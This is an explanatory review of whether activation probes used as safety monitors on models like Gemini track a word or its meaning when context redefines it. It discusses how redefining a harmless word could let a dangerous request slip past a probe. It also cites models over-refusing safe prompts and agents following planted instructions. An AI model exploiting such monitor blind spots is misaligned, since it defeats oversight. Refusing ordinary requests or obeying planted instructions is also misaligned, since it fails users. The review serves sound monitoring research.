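# Do activation probes for dangerous concepts still work when context changes what a word means?

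## What a probe reads, and what it means to change a word's meaning in context

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses some of those numbers to estimate whether the text has a certain property, such as being about medicine or asking for help with something dangerous. Researchers use probes to study what models represent. Companies have also begun to use them as safety monitors, because the model computes the numbers anyway and the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

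A text can change what a word means. A statute redefines an everyday term, a manual gives a common word a technical sense, or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text) sets up a local convention. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) starts from these cases, and its running example is a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest". Under that glossary, a later sentence about a doctor is about a forest. Does a probe for medical text then respond to the word or to its new meaning? The answer matters little for medicine but a good deal for a probe meant to detect dangerous requests, and it depends partly on how a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, carries information from one word to another.

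### From token to residual stream

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding in a table. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, an embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. "Doctor" has the same embedding in a hospital report and in a glossary that defines it as "forest". In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for abstract concepts such as ambition and envy at every level of several models, using the last token of each text. The probes scored close to 50%, or chance, at the embedding, because one token without context isn't enough to identify the concept, but did far better at higher levels.

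What lies higher up is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. For one token, after layer L, it is

h = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L

where e is the embedding and each u is one layer's update. The list h is an activation: the numbers a model computes at one token and one layer. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with toy models, but *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the same sum for the standard modern design.

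Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw only hints of components that cancel earlier additions. So a trace of the original word may well remain in the activation beside anything the context has contributed. The architecture allows that trace to remain or be cancelled, and we need experiments to find out which happens after a redefinition.

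Context affects a token's activation through attention. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. A head computes a "query" from the current token's activation, and a "key" and a "value" from each token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets. The head adds the weighted mix of values to the current token's residual stream. *Sightline* (2026) stresses that only attention moves information between tokens in a plain transformer, though some hybrid models have state-space layers that also do.

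### Attention runs only backwards

These models learn to predict the next token, so their designers prevent each token from drawing on later ones. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sentences that both begin "She loves summer". One continues with a dislike of the heat, the other with warm evenings. The activations over the three shared words are identical because the sentences differ only in the words that follow.

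In the glossary entry, "doctor" comes before "forest". No layer can give that first "doctor" its new meaning, because the token that carries the meaning comes later. A second "doctor" further down can have the new meaning, because attention heads there can attend to "forest". If a document uses a word for three pages and defines it on the fourth, the activations on the first three pages are exactly what they would have been without the definition, so no training of the probe can recover the new meaning from them.

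Repeating a sentence lets the activations on its early words reflect the words that come later. Springer and colleagues gave a model each sentence twice and averaged the activations over only the opening words of the second copy. Those averages now differed according to how the sentence ended. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that on tasks that label individual tokens, results kept improving with each additional copy.

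A later mention of a redefined word can carry the new meaning, but it may not. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, gave a large model a scrambled order for the days of the week and then followed its activations through a sentence naming a day. The activations still reflected the ordinary week at the day's token, but they reflected the scrambled order by the end of the sentence. A probe at the day's token and another at the end of the sentence could therefore indicate different orders, even if both worked correctly.

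### The linear probe

Most of the evidence concerns linear probes, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the results and adds an offset:

score = w·h + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. To find w and b, a developer runs labelled texts (medical or not, harmful or not) through the model, stores the activations and fits the weights so that positive examples score high and negative ones low. The usual method is logistic regression. A cruder method sets w to the average activation of the positive texts minus the average of the negative texts. Fitting a direction takes surprisingly little data. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically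 Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions for harmful intent from 100 examples of each class.

Putting the residual stream into the formula shows what a redefinition would have to do:

score = w·e + w·(u₁ + … + u_L) + b

The term w·e for "doctor" is the same in every text, so a definition can change the score only through the updates. If it changes their sum by Δ, the score changes by w·Δ. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that movement perpendicular to w does not change a probe's score. If Δ is perpendicular to w, it can be large, and the model can use the new meaning in its answers, while the probe's score stays the same.

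Whether w lines up with the meaning depends on the training texts. If every medical example contains "doctor", "patient" or "dose" and no other example does, a probe can fit the labels perfectly by detecting those words. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to prevent this by generating pairs of examples with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes another safeguard, the control task, which a probe can solve only by memorising. If a probe does well on the control task, its accuracy may come more from its own capacity than from the model. Even a probe that passes such checks shows only a correlation, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the property.

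The developer also has to pick which layer the probe reads. Kramár and colleagues fixed one near the middle of the model. Tsatsos tried every layer and kept whichever worked best on held-out training prompts. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the best layer ranged from 27 to 45, depending on the prompts.

A probe's result also depends on pooling, the rule that combines token scores or activations into one score for a whole text. In a 20-token text where "doctor" means forest, a medical probe might score that token 8 and every other token −1. The text looks medical if the probe uses the maximum score, 8, but not if it uses the mean, −0.55, or the last token's score, −1. Averaging helps prevent a problem that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) notes, where one token with a stray high value flags a whole text, but it also dilutes a real signal that sits in a few words. The last token can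 in principle draw on everything before it, but when Springer and colleagues used it to compare sentences, appending one random token to each sentence was enough to spoil the result.

The direction a probe finds can depend on the pooling rule. Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions at the same layer of the same models under two rules, one taking the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens and the other taking the last token's activation. The two directions were about 73° apart, yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when used with the other's pooling rule. There seems to be no single "harm direction" for a probe to find, and two good probes on the same model may react differently when context redefines a word.

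### AUROC and the threshold

A probe's AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose the medical probe gives four medical texts the scores 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 0.7, and four other texts 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and −1.8. If we pair each medical text with each of the others, the medical text scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, all except 0.7 against 1.2. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

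A monitor needs more than a ranking, because it raises an alarm only when a score is above a set threshold. At a threshold of 1.0, this probe misses one medical text and raises one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 1.5 removes only the false alarm, and lowering it to 0.5 removes only the miss. A change of subject or style might add 2 to all eight scores. The ranking would be the same and the AUROC would still be 0.94, but at a threshold of 1.0 three of the four non-medical texts would set off the alarm.

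Real probes show both effects. In Llorente-Saguer's tests on twelve small models, two ways of fitting the direction reached nearly the same average AUROC, 0.982 and 0.975. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm, one caught 80% of harmful prompts and the other 71%. A publicly available safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 30%. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set. The same thresholds caught between 19% and 34% of toxic prompts from another collection. A high AUROC on redefined words would therefore mean that the probe ranks examples well, but a monitor with a fixed threshold could still fail.

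### In-context rebinding

In-context rebinding means giving a familiar word, here called the redefined word, a new meaning within one text, by definition or by use, without changing the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) study both methods in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. An explicit instruction can tell the model to interpret "mouse" as "letter", while a sentence such as "The letter eats crumbs" only implies a new meaning by using "letter" where "mouse" belongs. In the model they tested, a single sentence of that kind had almost no effect without an instruction. Longer exposure can do more. *ICLR* (2025), a paper on in-context learning of representations, gave models long sequences in which familiar words followed one another according to an arbitrary map. Past a certain length, the models' activations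 rearranged fairly suddenly to fit the map. A text can therefore give a word a new meaning without the model adopting it. Uptake is the degree to which the model does adopt it.

Ordinary ambiguity differs from redefinition because the model has already learned the word's other sense. "How can I kill a Python process?" contains an alarming verb but asks how to stop a computer program. It resembles the prompts in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test suite that sets such harmless questions beside unsafe counterparts, like questions about killing a person. Programmers have used "kill" this way for decades, and the sense appears many times in a model's training data. Context only has to select that sense, whereas "doctor" has no existing sense of "forest" to select. The border is sometimes blurry, as Wang's test items include "thread" defined as "process", which is close to how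 programming texts already use the word. A probe that handles the Python question may have learned only that "kill" near "Python" is harmless, and it can't learn an arbitrary glossary's definitions in advance.

Established euphemisms also have a history of use. Forum users write "weed" for marijuana, and *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) treats the moderator's job as working out from many posts which words stand in for which listed terms. This works because a community shares the convention and repeats it. A model trained on similar posts can also store the meaning in its weights. A rebinding needs no community, and the new meaning holds only within the text that sets it.

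Rebinding gives a familiar word a new meaning in context, whereas encoding text, for example with a cipher, replaces the word but keeps the meaning. A probe that works on encoded text can detect a concept without its usual word, but it may still give the wrong result when that word appears with a different meaning.

### False alarms and misses

A probe that tracks words rather than their meaning in context will raise a false alarm when a text has given an alarming word a harmless meaning. It will also miss a dangerous meaning that a text has given to a harmless word, because its score will stay below the threshold.

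Because most requests are harmless, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. Kramár and colleagues want their monitor almost never to flag ordinary traffic, and when choosing a threshold they weight errors there ten times as heavily as misses. Röttger and colleagues documented the same kind of error in chat models that refuse safe requests. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of their 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, including a question about where to buy a can of coke. They attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words.

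Kramár and colleagues turn to monitoring because training models to reject harmful requests has not proved robust enough. Misses matter because a harmful request that the model fails to refuse and the probe fails to flag gets an answer, unless another safeguard stops it.

Adjusting the threshold normally reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, but with redefined words even that may fail. Suppose we redefine words in the eight texts so that the medical texts use forest words and the others use medical ones. A probe that follows only the words would give each group the other's scores, and its AUROC would fall from 0.94 to 0.06. Any threshold low enough to catch most of the medical texts would then flag all the others as well. A probe that follows the meaning would stay at 0.94. The two probes would give the same results on ordinary texts, where words and meanings go together,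 so a test that distinguishes them has to pair each vocabulary with each meaning.

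## How to test whether a probe follows the word or the meaning

The smallest test needs two words and two meanings. For example, a text can use "doctor" or "forest" to mean either a medical practitioner or a woodland, which gives four kinds of text, or cells. In two cells, the words keep their ordinary meanings. In the other two, the meanings are swapped, so "doctor" refers to a woodland or "forest" to a medical practitioner. A medical probe that tracks words will score both "doctor" cells high, while one that tracks meaning will score both cells about medical practitioners high. For a harm probe, the equivalent of "doctor" meaning a woodland is an alarming word with a harmless meaning.

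No published study appears to have scored a harm probe on all four cells. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same layout to cross truth with negation, writing each fact in a true and a false version, each with and without a negation.

### Building the cells

The sentence around the redefined word must not reveal its new meaning. If the text reads "The doctor was full of pines", a probe that only detects tree words will appear to track meaning. "They could see the doctor from the road" fits either meaning.

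The definition raises the same problem, because "doctor means forest" adds the word "forest" to the text. One remedy is to open every text with a two-line glossary. The ordinary version defines "doctor" as doctor and "forest" as forest, while the swapped version defines "doctor" as forest and "forest" as doctor. Both versions contain each word twice, so word counts can't distinguish the two meanings.

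Results from a single pair of words could also reflect quirks of that pair. To address this, Goworek and Dubossarsky used all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words in their behavioural experiments, so every word served both as the redefined word and as the new meaning. They then grouped the results by role.

A tester can read the probe at the later mention of the redefined word, at the tokens after it and at the end of the text. At the redefined word, "doctor" and "forest" start from different embeddings, so their scores will probably differ somewhat. If the text after that word is identical in all four cells, any difference in the later tokens' scores must have come through attention. A word effect there would mean that attention heads had carried forward some trace of the word or its old meaning. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) read only the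 final token, which is a full stop in all their statements.

### A toy model

The following model is the author's own illustration, not a published result. Suppose an activation contains just two ingredients, one for the word and one for the meaning:

h = a·s·u + b·m·v

Here s is +1 for "doctor" and −1 for "forest", and m is +1 for a medical meaning and −1 for a woodland one. The directions u and v are perpendicular and have length one. The numbers a and b measure how strongly the word and the meaning appear in the activation.

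Ordinary training data contain only the two agreeing cells. The average medical activation is a·u + b·v, and the average non-medical one is the exact opposite. A mean-difference probe subtracts one from the other, and after halving the result, which changes only the scale, its weights are

w = a·u + b·v

Multiplying this by an activation gives

score = a²·s + b²·m

"Doctor" with its ordinary meaning scores a² + b², and "doctor" meaning a woodland scores a² − b². The table gives these scores for a model in which the word is three times as strong as the meaning, and for one in which the reverse is true.

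| Word | Meaning | In ordinary training data? | Score, a = 3, b = 1 | Score, a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | medical | yes | 10 | 10 |
| doctor | woodland | no | 8 | −8 |
| forest | medical | no | −8 | 8 |
| forest | woodland | yes | −10 | −10 |

The two probes agree exactly on ordinary texts, so no amount of ordinary test data can distinguish them. With a threshold of zero, one classifies every conflicting text correctly and the other gets them all wrong. Logistic regression doesn't help, because training it on two opposite points gives the same direction.

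A probe can use the word even when the meaning alone is enough to separate the classes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for classifiers that maximize the gap between two classes. Logistic regression approaches such a classifier when trained long enough on separable data. In the toy model with a = 3 and b = 1, the gap along v alone is 2. Using the word as well widens it to about 6.3, so the classifier uses the word even though it gains no accuracy. Their proof requires the word and the label to be correlated only among the examples nearest the boundary.

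The four scores also reveal how much of a probe's response comes from the word and how much from the meaning. Writing S for the average score in a cell:

word effect = ¼ [S(doctor, medical) + S(doctor, woodland) − S(forest, medical) − S(forest, woodland)]

meaning effect = ¼ [S(doctor, medical) − S(doctor, woodland) + S(forest, medical) − S(forest, woodland)]

For the scores 10, 8, −8 and −10, the effect of the word is 9 and the effect of the meaning is 1, so the word accounts for 90% of the response. The word was only three times as strong as the meaning in the activation, but the mean-difference probe weights each by its strength, which squares the ratio.

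A third combination subtracts the scores in the conflicting cells from those in the agreeing ones. It is zero in the toy model but might not be in a real one, for instance if the probe's score drops whenever a glossary is strange, whatever the words mean.

### Negation as a real case

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A plain statement is true exactly when the city and country match, and a negated one exactly when they don't. If we treat the match as the word and truth as the meaning, plain statements fill the cells where word and meaning agree, and negated statements fill the cells where they conflict.

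In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes separated true plain statements from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. The toy model gives this result when a is larger than b.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along a direction that reverses under negation, and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for the reversing direction and 0.1 for the other. Both were about 0.33 at layer 12, and by the middle layers the direction that doesn't reverse was dominant. Probes fitted to plain statements at those layers also worked on negated ones. So b can overtake a in later layers even though the probe's training data stay the same. This result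 may not carry over to a glossary that calls a forest a doctor, because models are trained on countless sentences containing "not" but have no comparable training on such a glossary.

### Partial uptake

So far the toy model has assumed that the language model fully adopts the new meaning. To allow for partial uptake, let m take any value from +1, where "doctor" keeps its old meaning, to −1, where it has fully acquired the new one. The score of "doctor" is then

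a² + m·b²

With a = 3 and b = 1, it falls only from 10 to 8 as uptake goes from none to complete. With a = 1 and b = 3, it falls from 10 to −8, crossing zero at m = −1/9, just past the halfway point.

This makes a high score hard to interpret on its own. A score of 8 can come from the word-dominated model after complete uptake, or from the meaning-dominated model when it has barely adopted the definition and m has fallen only to 7/9. In the second case, the probe correctly reflects what the activation contains, so retraining the probe wouldn't fix anything.

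### Training on all four cells

If a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of texts from all four cells and labels them by meaning, the word term cancels in each class's average. The medical class contains activations a·u + b·v and −a·u + b·v, which average to b·v, and the other class averages to −b·v. The probe's weights become w = b·v, and its score is b²·m whichever word appears. For b = 1 the scores are 1 and −1, and for b = 3 they are 9 and −9.

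The balance has to be close. If a share p of each class comes from agreeing cells, the weights are

w = (2p − 1)·a·u + b·v

With a = 3 and b = 1, the word still outweighs the meaning unless p is below 5/9, so more than 44% of the training texts must be redefinitions. Adding a few to an ordinary dataset would therefore help this probe very little. Logistic regression does better in this noiseless example, where it would eventually converge to v if the training set included any conflicting examples from both classes and nothing penalised large weights.

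A developer can also remove the word's effect by training only on texts that contain "doctor", half with each meaning, and then testing on texts that contain "forest". Kumar and colleagues use this method to train a "clean" reference classifier, then compare other classifiers with it on texts where word and meaning conflict. Their spuriousness score is the absolute value of one minus the ratio of the other classifier's accuracy to the clean one's. If a probe gets 45% of these texts right and the clean classifier gets 90%, the probe's score is 0.5.

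*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. Probes trained on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.86 on 70 such pairs across five models. For three of those models, classifiers trained on activations from labeled pairs reached at least 0.98 on held-out pairs. The activations therefore contained a distinction that the broadly trained probes only partly captured. But the study didn't redefine any words, and text-only classifiers trained on the same pairs did almost as well, so the activation classifiers may have relied largely on differences in wording.

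### What the toy model leaves out

In a real model, u and v need not be perpendicular. Let c be their dot product, which is zero at a right angle. A probe trained on the agreeing cells still gives "doctor" meaning a woodland a score of a² − b², because the extra terms cancel. But training on all four cells no longer removes the word. The score becomes

b²·m + a·b·c·s

With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0.5, "doctor" scores 0.5 when it means a woodland, but it should score below zero. This happens even though the training data were perfectly balanced.

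*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) explains that when features overlap, the direction along which a property changes the activation can differ from the direction a classifier should measure. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) corrects for this by adjusting the difference between the class averages for the covariance of the data. In the toy case, this kind of correction can discount variation along u, which within each class comes only from the choice of word.

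The model also assumes that the effects of word and meaning add. A transformer might represent "a doctor that means a forest" in a way that resembles neither an ordinary doctor nor an ordinary forest. The model also treats a and b as constants, though they probably vary with the word, the layer and the token, as the negation results suggest for layers. Real activations also carry information about the topic, the style and many other things that can shift a score. The four-cell test is still useful when these assumptions fail, because it only compares scores, but the split into a² and b² is less reliable.

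### Controls

Wang's neutral redefined word is another way to separate the word from the meaning. Wang replaces "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class", in both the definition and the later mention, and keeps "forest" as the new meaning. In the toy model, a perfectly neutral word has s = 0, so its score is b²·m. With a = 3 and b = 1, when both words mean "forest", "class" scores −1 and "doctor" scores 8. The difference of 9 is the contribution of the word "doctor". Wang averages over several neutral words for each item, which reduces the influence of any one word's remaining associations.

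Another control includes a definition in the text but doesn't apply it. For example, the text might include the swapped glossary but state that it belongs to another document, so "doctor" in the next sentence has its ordinary meaning. If the probe's score still changes, the definition's mere presence may be responsible. Goworek and Dubossarsky saw a similar effect in a model's output. When a definition was irrelevant to the sentence the model was completing, the preferred completion stayed the same but the probabilities changed. They attribute this to priming, in which a word becomes more likely because it appeared earlier.

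A **text-only baseline** is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but given only the text. Tsatsos built versions from single words, word pairs, short strings of characters and the length of the prompt. If such a classifier matches the probe's accuracy, that accuracy is no evidence that the probe detects more than vocabulary. The probe may still work differently from the baseline. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that success with part of the input shows only that a cue exists, not that a model uses it.

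A baseline's failure can also mislead. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset that encodes each label in two code words, placed in separate sentences. A classifier can predict the label from both sentences but does no better than chance with only one. The crossed design has the same structure because the meaning depends on both the glossary and the later word. A word-counting baseline must therefore fail on it, so its failure is no evidence that a probe follows the meaning. A probe trained on all four cells could have memorised that "doctor" under a swapped glossary counts as non-medical. A tester can check for this with word pairs that weren't in the training data.

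*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) contains emotional stories without emotion keywords, each with a matched neutral version. Two word-list tools didn't rate the emotional stories as more emotional than the neutral ones, but a classifier that takes context into account did. A probe that passes this kind of test can detect a meaning without its usual words, but it could still follow a misleading word.

A probe that beats every text-only baseline still has no access to information missing from the text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that an activation is a fixed function of the model's input, so an ideal classifier given that whole input could do at least as well. The probe has an advantage because the model has already put some of the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure that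 advantage directly by testing what a representation adds to a baseline such as the word's identity. With this method they found that properties like part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control task by giving every word in a vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every context. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

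Because the control task gives each word the same label in every context, control accuracy shows how easily a probe could follow the word if training rewarded it. The linear probe scored 71.2% on this task with 45 possible tags, which suggests that keeping a probe simple gives only partial protection. Hewitt and Liang also found that moving from the first to the second layer of the language model ELMo lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.6 points but raised selectivity from 26.0 to 31.4. They suggest that word identity may be easier to read in the first layer.

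Other researchers dispute what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks little like language because it gives "love" only one tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read activations from a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. That dependence is acceptable when testing redefined words, because a probe can follow the word only if the activations encode it.

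Hewitt and Liang's version labels individual words, so a tester would have to adapt it for a probe that labels meanings in context. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem, because a state's position in a model's written reasoning could by itself help predict success. Its control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. For redefinitions, a tester could similarly shuffle the meaning labels among texts that contain the same word. A probe that beats this control must be detecting something besides the word.

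The tester also has to check whether the model adopted the new meaning, for example by having it complete a sentence and comparing the probabilities of completions that fit the old and new meanings. This only tests the point where the model answers. The new meaning may not have reached the token the probe reads, as David and Fomin found with scrambled weekdays.

### Reporting each cell separately

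A single AUROC over all the texts can hide complete failure on redefined words. Suppose the toy probe with a = 3 and b = 1 is tested on 100 medical and 100 non-medical texts, where 95 in each class use ordinary meanings and 5 use swapped ones. Its AUROC is 0.9975, but at a threshold of zero it gets all ten redefined texts wrong, and its AUROC on those ten alone is 0.

A perfect AUROC over all four cells together doesn't guarantee that a chosen threshold will work. In the toy model with a = 1 and b = 3, suppose uptake is incomplete and m for "doctor" has reached −0.5, with a matching change for "forest". "Doctor" meaning a woodland scores −3.5, and "forest" meaning a medical practitioner scores 3.5. Every medical text scores above every non-medical text, so the AUROC is 1. But a developer who has seen only ordinary texts, with scores of 10 and −10, might reasonably choose a threshold of 5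 to avoid false alarms. With that threshold, the monitor would miss every medical text that uses "forest".

Schwarz's probes had the opposite problem. They scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But they also scored harmless requests on these topics much higher than the harmless requests in the broad data. Thresholds set on the broad data therefore flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests on these topics.

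Gao found a more extreme gap in a test of AI agents that read planted instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an agent would follow the instructions. At a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and treats the result as insufficiently supported, but the two missing cases are unlikely to explain why the probe detected none.

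Gao also calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless texts to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of harmless texts will score above a threshold. With only 59, the threshold must be the highest score among them. A threshold meant to hold for harmless redefinitions would need at least 59 independent texts from the relevant conflicting cell. Fifty-nine sentences about the same doctor and forest wouldn't be independent, because they would share any quirks of those two words.

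## Experiments that redefine a familiar word

A probe can respond to a word's new meaning only if the language model represents that meaning. Models have become much better at applying new definitions since 2023. However, a model may still apply one definition and fail to apply the next, and the old meaning often still affects its output.

### From flipped labels to stated definitions

Some of the early evidence comes from prompts with flipped labels. In these prompts, every positive example review is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive", and the model then has to label a new review. The examples redefine the two labels without stating a definition. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the swap would score near 0%. When they flipped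 all the examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The older GPT-3 models fell only to chance level.

Training models to follow instructions made this worse. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, never scored below random guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary labels restored the lost ability, even though that training included no flipped labels.

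Small models still struggle with flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label for 51.6% of the reviews in one dataset and 52.6% in another. The paper's headline result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but any model would score zero because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

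Stated definitions were also hard for the models of 2023. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes a task called Redefine, in which a typical prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The smallest model in every series scored above chance, but in more than half of the series, the largest scored at or below chance. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave 1,244 items from this task to current models. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it on only 63.0%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers.

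Models that follow most redefinitions can still fail on some. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) included seven puzzles that redefine a logical operator or gate. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved five. Claude and ChatGPT failed on different definitions. ChatGPT ignored a prompt's definition of AB as A + B, which Claude applied. Claude rejected a prompt that redefined a NAND gate to behave like an AND gate, although ChatGPT accepted it. Seven puzzles are far too few to rank the models.

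The model may also not receive the definition at all, because many systems that answer questions about long documents give it only a few retrieved passages. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on commercial contracts, only 29% to 44% of the passage sets contained the relevant definition. Familiar words are especially misleading when the definition is missing. When GPT-6 Astra was tested on invented company vocabularies without definitions, it got 36.5% of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. A short definition drafted from the source cut its overall error rate from 18.2% to 1.8%.

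Real contracts were harder. When given definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions or from definitions that refer to other parts of the contract, so they may not all be failures to apply the definition.

### What makes uptake more or less likely

Translation is a convenient way to test whether a model adopts a new definition, because the output usually shows which meaning the model used. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave new English meanings to 150 familiar Mandarin nouns. In one prompt, they told the model that the word for "programmer" means "apple" and asked it to translate a sentence containing that word. Across nine models, 75% of the translations used the new meaning. The rate was 25% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B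 and 98% for Gemma-3-27B.

The choice of word and sentence also mattered. Models used the new meaning for 71% of the most common nouns and 79% of the least common. They used it in 86% of sentences that suited the new meaning, such as one about ripeness, but in only 64% of those that suited the old one, such as one about employment. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the overall rate from 75% to 57%. Someone testing a probe could easily change any of these without intending to change uptake.

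When the prompt told models to ignore the new definitions, 60% of translations still used them. This complicates the control in which a text contains a glossary but says the glossary belongs to another document. If a probe's score changes in that control, the model may have applied the glossary anyway, so the tester has to measure how often the model uses the new meanings there too.

Reasoning before answering helped one model, GPT-5.5, ignore the new meaning when told to. Under that instruction, it used the new meaning in 29% of translations without reasoning and in none with reasoning. With reasoning, it still adopted the new meaning almost every time under the other instructions. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen3 models, which then used the new meaning almost always, even when told to ignore it.

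### One sentence can undo a definition

Goworek and Dubossarsky gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only model they tested, a definition followed by an incomplete sentence, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". They used 870 ordered word pairs and recorded the probability of each word in the pair as the next word.

The definition worked well by itself. Averaged over all the pairs, telling the model to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", raised the probability of the substituted word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. Adding one sentence between the definition and the incomplete sentence could preserve, weaken or reverse this effect, as the table shows for "mouse" and "letter".

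| Definition | Sentence that follows | Relation | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | reinforcing | almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | competing | the preferred word changes from "letter" back to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | contradicting | "mouse" falls sharply and "letter" rises |
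| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | compatible | "mouse" falls but "letter" hardly changes |

The contradicting sentence uses the words in the opposite way from the definition, so a reversal is understandable. The competing case is more surprising, because one ordinary sentence about a mouse reversed the model's preference even though it was compatible with defining "letter" as mouse. For "doctor" defined as "forest", the equivalent would be a sentence that calls a forest a forest, which a real document could easily contain. A clear glossary at the start of a text may therefore have lost much of its effect by the time the redefined word returns.

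In the compatible case, the definition gives "mouse" a new meaning, but the sentence then uses the word in its ordinary sense. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that "mouse" therefore has two meanings in the text, which weakens its link to the new meaning without creating a link in the other direction.

The sentences had little effect without a definition, so repetition of a recent word doesn't explain the whole pattern. It may explain part of it, and the experiment can't separate repetition from a change of meaning. Goworek and Dubossarsky also ask the model to interpret a word differently but measure which word it produces. In one of the four alternative wordings, they told the model to change only its interpretation, not its choice of words. A model that followed this instruction would have kept completing sentences normally, but they report the same overall pattern for every wording. The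 completions may therefore reflect a habit of word choice as much as an understanding of the definition.

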